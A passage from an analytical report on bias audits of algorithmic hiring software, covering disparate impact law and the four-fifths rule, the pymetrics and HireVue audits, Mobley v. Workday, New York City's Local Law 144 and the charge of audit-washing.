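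Better figures would have to come mainly from the companies, which have reasons to withhold them. McGregor notes that the records a company needs to make its product safer can also expose it to liability. Laws require some reporting, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act does not require authorities to publish the reports they receive, and that California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few developers. So a wrongful arrest in Kentucky or a stopped benefit payment in the Netherlands would not have to appear in any public count.

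## Disparate impact law as a standard of proof

Incident reports are hard to turn into rates because nobody knows how often people use the systems. Employers, however, know how many people applied for a job and how many they rejected, and American law has accepted those numbers as evidence of discrimination for more than fifty years. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even without proof of intent to discriminate. Companies that sell or audit hiring software took their best-known pass mark from this doctrine but left out most of the rest. The federal government is now abandoning the doctrine.

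### From Griggs to a three-part test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and not only at motives.

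Almost any job requirement affects some groups more than others, so the Court let employers defend a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance. In 1975, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, it asked whether another test could serve the employer without the same racial effect. Congress put the whole sequence into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, describes how a case now proceeds:

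1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The word "particular" comes from a dispute over Alaskan salmon canneries. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because a workforce can become unbalanced for many innocent reasons, and that the workers had to identify the hiring practice responsible. An auditor of hiring software therefore has to compare the people the software passed with the people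 it assessed, rather than rely on the make-up of the employer's staff.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined three other federal agencies in adopting the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. If s is the share of a group that the employer selects, and s\* is the share of the most-selected group, then the impact ratio is

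r = s / s\*,

and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

With few applicants, a ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore read the EEOC's guidance as also requiring statistical significance, which they measure with a two-sample z-test. If n and n\* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, the selection rate for both groups together is

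p = (s·n + s\*·n\*) / (n + n\*),

and the test statistic is

z = (s\* − s) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n\*)].

If the two groups had the same chance of selection, z would be at least 1.96 in absolute value only about 5% of the time.

The two measures often disagree. If an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6 but z is only 0.9, so the gap could easily be chance. If it selects 48% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 100,000 from the other, z is nearly 9 but the ratio is 0.96, so the gap is real but too small to violate the rule.

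The ratio also depends on counting acceptances rather than rejections. A screen that passes 90% of Black applicants and 98% of white applicants has a ratio of 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though it rejects Black applicants at five times the rate of white applicants. The agencies chose 0.8 as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases to examine more closely, and applicants fare about the same at a ratio of 0.79 as at 0.81.

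### What auditors took and what they left

A closer look means checking whether the test works. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes three kinds of evidence that the guidelines accept. Test scores may correlate with results on the job, such as sales. The test may consist of tasks from the job, such as a coding exercise for a programmer. Or it may measure a trait that the job requires, such as leadership.

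In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants, including questionnaires, games and video interviews. Fifteen mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance. Only five gave any information about validation, and two of those only claimed to have done it. Three companies (HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics) cited the four-fifths rule. Of those three, only pymetrics also published validation evidence, in the form of a small case study.

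The companies may have had better evidence and not put it on their websites. But the pattern makes sense, because calculating an impact ratio takes only two counts for each group, and an engineer can adjust a model until it passes. Validating a test requires following the people the employer hired and measuring how well they work. Even then, the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

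An audit that reports only the impact ratio can therefore pass a bad screening method or fail a lawful one. Choosing applicants by lottery would pass if enough people applied, though it would be useless to the employer and arbitrary to everyone rejected. Many auditors treat an unequal effect as conclusive, but courts treat it as a reason to demand an explanation, so a typing test for typists might fail the audit and still be lawful.

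Asking for validation would not solve everything, because employers might find it too easy to justify hiring software, as Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). A hiring model is built to predict some measure of a good employee, so it will usually correlate with that measure. If the measure is a prejudiced manager's rating, the model can be "valid" because it reproduces the prejudice. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same fault. To cover the whole doctrine, an auditor would have to examine both what the model predicts and how accurately it does so.

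Psychologists who design employment tests apply a standard much like the one Flores and colleagues used to defend COMPAS. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the American Psychological Association's principles explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes, so a hiring test could meet those principles and still fail the four-fifths rule.

### Two jobs and one average

An auditor also has to decide which applicants to count together. Suppose one company's software screens applicants for a finance job and a warehousing job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

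| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| Warehousing | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 | 2.9 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

In finance, the combined selection rate is 80 out of 200, or 0.4, so z = 0.2 / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02) = 2.9. The finance screen fails both tests for Black applicants, but an auditor who pooled the two jobs would find equal selection rates. Selecting other Black applicants for warehouse jobs does not help a Black applicant who wanted to work in finance.

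The warehousing screen also fails, in this case for white applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that the *Griggs* opinion spoke of preference for any group, "minority or majority", though some legal scholars have argued that only minorities can bring disparate impact claims.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose the finance screen recommends 30% of applicants from each group and the warehousing screen recommends 70%. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose finance and the rest warehousing, while 80 of 100 white applicants choose warehousing and the rest finance, the pooled rates are 38% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants. The ratio is 0.61, although each screen recommends both groups at the same rate.

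### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues showed that the finance-and-warehousing problem occurs in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, one of the three companies that had cited the four-fifths rule. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

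Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics's own database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

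The table shows the results for people who reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (%) | 52.5 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Share of those with adverse impact (%) | 10.6 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule when the figures are pooled across positions, as researchers at pymetrics had reported earlier. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data, and 82 of those (10.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications Black applicants made. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the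 most-recommended group, another 11,513 of those applications would have succeeded at this stage.

With so many positions, some will fail by chance. Before any correction, 136 positions failed for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues applied a standard correction that left 82 and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of those, or about four. There may be slightly more false alarms than that, because they compared each group with whichever group did best at that position. The best rate is partly luck, so the measured gaps tend to be a little too wide, but this could not plausibly account for most of the 82.

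Missing information is a bigger problem, because about 60% of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since many affected applicants and positions are missing from their figures. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race fare differently from people who don't.

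The applicants also came from around the world. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is a reasonable standard for all of them, but Title VII would not cover many of these positions.

The finding is more surprising because pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it, and a study the company paid for had confirmed this for seven models. One possible explanation is that a model can pass a test for adverse impact on its maker's data but fail it on actual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

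The researchers did not study whether the games predicted success at work, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally good model with a smaller disparity. Their evidence covers only the unequal effect, which they acknowledge would not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. They also don't know how recruiters used the recommendations. They treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position received about 2,400 applications, more than a recruiter could read. Many people therefore probably lost a chance at a job, but the records do not show who they were or whether they could have done the work.

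The study also measured a harm that disparate impact law does not address. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person who plays badly once may fail at one employer after another. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on Kline, Rose and Walters's fictitious job applications, they found no such excess.

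In a simulation where people applied more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Someone rejected everywhere by the same software may have no claim under Title VII unless the rejections correlate with race, sex or another protected trait.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules under Title VI, a different part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional.

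The office argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will manage those results by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. The office therefore says courts should treat a disparity only as a clue to intentional discrimination.

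This would make all three parts of the test easier for employers. The employer would need to show only that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The applicant would first have to prove that the practice caused the disparity, and later that an alternative was just as effective and no more costly.

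The worry about quotas is serious, because an employer can raise its impact ratio by adjusting results by race without making the test any better at finding good workers. But the office's reading fits poorly with *Griggs*, where the Court held that the absence of discriminatory intent was no defence. The office answers, correctly, that there was good reason to suspect intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Court did not base its decision on this.

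The office's stronger argument relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court might limit Title VII in the same way, but it has not yet done so.

Other agencies have followed. The Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance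 on how employers should treat criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review.

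None of this repeals the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. As the National Law Review notes, withdrawing the guidelines would leave employers liable but remove the official method of defending themselves. Courts may keep using the guidelines' principles because they reflect decades of research and case law.

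Some states and cities are moving the other way. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires audits of some hiring software. A company that hires in several states may therefore have to meet the strictest of their standards, whatever the federal agencies do.

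### Mobley v. Workday

An important American case about hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He alleged that its algorithms discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

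In May 2025, federal judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, the court refused to dismiss claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

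On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday says the classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday also says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age collective. Lin will hear the motion to break up the collective on 9 March 2027, according to Mills.

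Workday's main factual argument is about what counts as a particular practice. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two companies built these features with different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up.

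If that is right, a single disparity figure for all of Workday's customers could, like the pooled figure for finance and warehousing, hide discrimination at some employers or suggest it where there was none. Bommasani and colleagues urge regulators and auditors to test each position separately, which is the better way to find adverse impact. But the more the results vary between positions, the more easily a vendor can argue that applicants should sue individually, which few rejected applicants can afford. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that one feature had a similar effect wherever employers used it.

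The federal retreat affects the age claim least. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims for age in 2005, under a separate statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them alone. The office's constitutional objection is strongest for race, and Mobley's race claim is the one that would be weakened if courts adopted the office's reading.

### When the legal backing weakens

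An impact ratio of 0.6 describes the same gap in January 2027 as it did in January 2025, even if a guideline is repealed in between. The repeal may change whether anyone has to explain that gap.

Suppose one of the 82 positions where pymetrics's models had an adverse impact on Black applicants was in the United States. Under the older reading, an applicant who proved the disparity could make the employer show that the games were related to the job. A lawsuit could therefore have produced the evidence that Bommasani and colleagues lacked. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the games would probably count as job-related from the start. The applicant would have to prove that an equally good alternative existed, using development records that only the vendor has.

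The loss of data could do more lasting damage. In July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workers, as Greene (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so auditors of hiring software would lose little directly. A separate proposal matters more to them because it would end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep the records needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. Auditors cannot calculate impact ratios by race without knowing applicants' race.

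Some employers will keep testing their software because they can still be sued. But the National Law Review advises them to test it through their lawyers, so that legal privilege protects the results. This is sensible for the employer, but it means the public and outside researchers may never see the tests. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will make vendors less willing to share data, which is one reason they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

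Vendors that try to correct their models may also face a new legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor could be breaking the law if it discarded a model for failing the four-fifths rule, and it would have less to justify if it had never tested the model.

Auditors can keep using 0.8 as a convention, but they will no longer have a federal guideline to back it. They will have to show that the screen turned away people who could have done the job, or that a fairer screen would have worked just as well. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, argues that the Civil Rights Act holds every screening device to the same test: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

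## Paid and mandated audits, and the charge of audit-washing

Buolamwini and Gebru could send Microsoft photographs without its permission, and ProPublica got its records under Florida's open-records laws, but an auditor who wants to read a company's source code usually needs the company's consent. The company can then limit what the auditor sees, asks and publishes, and it often pays for the audit. New York City requires audits of some hiring software, which gives employers a reason to buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the rule.

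At worst, a company uses an audit to make a system look acceptable without answering the main objections to it, which critics call audit-washing. The company can do this without falsifying anything, by commissioning an honest audit limited to easy questions.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, the hiring-games company whose records Bommasani and colleagues later studied, said that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained any that failed. In 2020 it paid a team at Northeastern University to check this. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) call the work a cooperative audit because the company gave access to outsiders. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, the team's contract with pymetrics made its members internal auditors.

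The auditors took unusual care over the terms. Pymetrics paid the university in full, through a research grant, before it saw any findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results, but had to give the company 30 days to fix a problem before discussing it in public. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, posts the contract and budget on a page called *Algorithm Audits*, where he adds that he had to promise not to work for any of the company's competitors.

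Pymetrics gave the auditors internal manuals, source code and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was a blank template. Six came from recent client work, five picked at random by pymetrics and one chosen because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The last came with the full data for one client, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched an employee build and release a model, to check that the company really worked this way.

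They asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule as the manuals described? It did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- Did the models use race or sex as an input? They did not. The company used those details only to test finished models.
- Could a client sneak a biased model past the test by supplying distorted data about its employees? The auditors tried and failed.
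- Could a careless or malicious employee release an untested model? Nothing in the software prevented it, but staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection.
- Did the way pymetrics filled in missing game results distort the bias test? Some groups had more missing results than others, but other ways of filling them in did not change whether the model passed.

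The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. They first reported their findings in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which they wrote alone, and later blacked out one section of the public version at the company's request. The better-known conference paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, the employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or change the audit's methods or results. The division of labour is clear, but the company still appears as a co-author of its own audit.

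### How a model could pass and then fail

Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions that used pymetrics's models. The results are compatible because the Northeastern team checked a test that pymetrics ran before anyone had applied.

For that test, pymetrics used a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 people who had played its games before and had stated their race and sex. It built the group to contain equal numbers from each protected category. Applicants for a particular job may play differently from this group. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.90. If it then recommends 60% of the white applicants for a job and 45% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.75, and the model fails the four-fifths rule even though the code works as the manual describes.

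The auditors saw this danger and wrote that they could not directly audit whether the reference group resembled real applicants. They reported reassuring but incomplete figures from pymetrics about who was in the group. They also relied on the company's statement that it retested models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed. But they did not audit the retesting, which should have caught the problem Bommasani and colleagues found.

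Under their agreement with pymetrics, the auditors also promised not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They chose not to examine whether the games predict success at work because, as computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge it. An employer accused of disparate impact would have to answer that question in court.

All of this is in the paper, so a careful reader should not be misled, but summaries leave much of it out. Alex Engler's paper for the Brookings Institution, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, is critical of company audits in general but says this one established that the modelling process "met a legal bar for non-discrimination". The auditors had established only that the company applied a rule of thumb to its own reference data.

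### HireVue

HireVue, which sells video interviews and other assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. By Engler's account, ORCAA examined the documents for one assessment and judged from them that the assessment met the legal standard. It spent the rest of the audit talking with HireVue's staff and outside groups about possible improvements. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data, test its models, or look at the kinds of model most likely to be biased.

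Engler writes that HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and made people accept a nondisclosure agreement before they could read it, so journalists could read the report but not freely quote from it. HireVue's conduct is a much clearer case of audit-washing than pymetrics, and ORCAA's work was not the main cause. A review of documents can be useful to the company that orders it, as long as the company does not present it as a test of its products.

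### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 prohibits an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law applies to employers and employment agencies, although most of them rent the software from a vendor and cannot see how it works.

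The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It need not cover age or disability. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so it does not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

Many tools give applicants a score rather than a yes or no. The auditor of such a tool reports the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.33.

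The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two companies can therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicant, with only one needing an audit. An employer that wants to avoid the law can say that its recruiters weigh the score and the résumé equally, and applicants have no way to check.

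### What employers published

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13 (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

The study cannot show whether those numbers reflect widespread lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software, have decided that the law does not cover its software, or have put the audit somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

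The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has good reason to keep it private. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit based on a published ratio could cost far more.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) draws on a larger collection of 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. The research team, which includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for more than a year. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if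 any of them is low.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that uses data from few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results for HireVue tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Readers often cannot tell whose records the auditor pooled.

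If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data. About 16% of the reports used it. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The result of such an audit depends on that function, so it would be much the same for any hiring tool.

Missing information about applicants was a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much it could matter. If a tool assessed *n* applicants known to belong to a group and selected *s* of them, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

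s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is reached if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. Suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 known Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.91. With another 50 applicants of unknown race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and the ratio from 0.61 to 1.21.

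On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on applicants the auditor left out, but they don't estimate how many tools have an adverse impact.

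Some auditors and vendors were much more confident. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed anyone. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were free of any bias.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in December 2025, called that enforcement ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring software that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt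 report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

The department had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The 32 companies came from outside researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison excludes employers that had published none.

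The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations, but this is less persuasive because few complaints had been reaching it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators itself.

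Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and the department gave a lack of resources, rather than of authority, as its reason for waiting for complaints. In November, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and is interested in algorithmic decisions as well as pricing and subscriptions. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

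### Audits that mislead

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the charge in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warning that a poorly defined audit can give false assurance and hide the problems it should reveal. They wanted every audit to make clear who audited what, why, and by what standard. Readers of the New York reports often cannot answer those questions. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs employers used the tool for.

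Engler attributes the weakness to auditors' financial dependence on their clients, since a firm that keeps delivering bad news may run out of them. Financial auditors face the same temptation to please clients, but they also have reasons to be rigorous. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it missed a suspected fraud of about $2 billion at the German payments company Wirecard. Accountants also have detailed professional standards, and investors can sue them for negligence. By contrast, when hiring software discriminates, the vendor does not go bankrupt, the rejected applicants seldom find out, and the auditor is usually not liable.

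Engler points out that university researchers did the more thorough of the two audits he compares, and a firm that depends on such contracts for income did the weaker one. Two cases are too few to show that independence made the difference, especially since pymetrics also agreed to much more access than HireVue did. The New York reports are slightly better evidence, because they involve eleven auditing firms and many of the same faults. But some of those faults come from the law, which lets even an auditor with no financial interest pool data from several employers and report shares above the median.

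### Systems that should not exist

Other critics object even to audits without these faults. In the satire *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into food. They used standard audit methods to make it fairer, more accountable and more transparent, and it ended up doing very well by those standards while still killing people.

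The same objection followed audits of face recognition. In a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black people had no reason to help software recognise them better when the police would use it against them. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police jailed after a false match, might disagree, because a more accurate system might have spared him. But accuracy also makes it more practical to track people who have done nothing wrong. An audit of error rates helps people judge the danger of false matches, but it has almost no bearing on whether the police should be able to track everyone.

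In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe a less extreme version that they call "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor certifies that the system meets the target. The public then sees the audit but not the choice. Their example is the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need.

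They propose that auditors also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. Auditors would also have to record what alternatives the institution considered, including not automating at all. Asking these questions about pymetrics would have raised the issue of whether an employer should judge applicants by how they play games, which the Northeastern team set aside.

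These questions have no numerical threshold like 0.8, and people who disagree about policing or welfare will disagree about the answers. An auditor who declares a system illegitimate is making a political judgement and needs some authority to make it. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose adding the questions to existing procurement reviews and impact assessments, where a public body can still decide not to buy the system.

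A more rigorous audit would address the complaint that audits are weak, but it could worsen the problem of audits lending respectability to a harmful system, because people would have better reason to trust the system. How much respectability an audit confers is an empirical question, and neither the satire nor the essays measure it.

### What defenders of audits can say

Even a limited audit may be better than secrecy. Engler thinks HireVue's audit made the company slightly more transparent than a private review would have. He compares HireVue with Amazon, which found that an experimental résumé tool was biased against women and eventually abandoned it without telling the public. Reuters reported this years later. This defence works only if the company describes its audit honestly, since a reader who believes a false summary is worse off than one who knows nothing. Pymetrics is a better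 example because it opened its code to one team and later gave another team the records that revealed the adverse impact.

Audits have also helped to end products, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only legitimise them. Amazon's own testing exposed the fault in its résumé tool. IBM left the face recognition market two years after Gender Shades, but it did so during nationwide protests against police violence, so the audit was at most one cause. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of Local Law 144, even though nobody was enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on how those employers choose people now, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

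Most defenders also want reform. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit every audit to a public archive, because some had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. Engler wants auditors to have no other business with the company, to choose a representative sample of models, and to drop the Northeastern team's assumption that the company was acting in good faith. In *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022) looked at how auditing works in fields such as finance and environmental regulation. They recommended an official body to accredit auditors, legal protection and guaranteed access for outsiders whom the company has not hired, and a duty to act on audit findings.

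An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. The result may also not carry over to algorithmic audits, because a chimney's emissions are easier to remeasure than a hiring decision is to recheck.

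A different source of payment would probably have changed little in the pymetrics audit, because the Northeastern team had already secured its fee and its right to publish. The team lacked data on the outcomes of real applicants for each position. A law could require companies to give auditors this data, and an auditor could then catch a model that passes in the laboratory but fails in use. In New York, such a finding would have no direct effect unless the law changed further, because Local Law 144 does not require an employer to stop using a tool that fails.

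## How long an audit result stays true

New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for a year, although the software may change during that time. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all replaced their face-analysis products within months of the Gender Shades audit. The risk of relying on an outdated audit is even greater for an employer that screens applicants with a model running on a provider's computers, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. The employer sends each application to a model by name and cannot see which model is actually running under that name.

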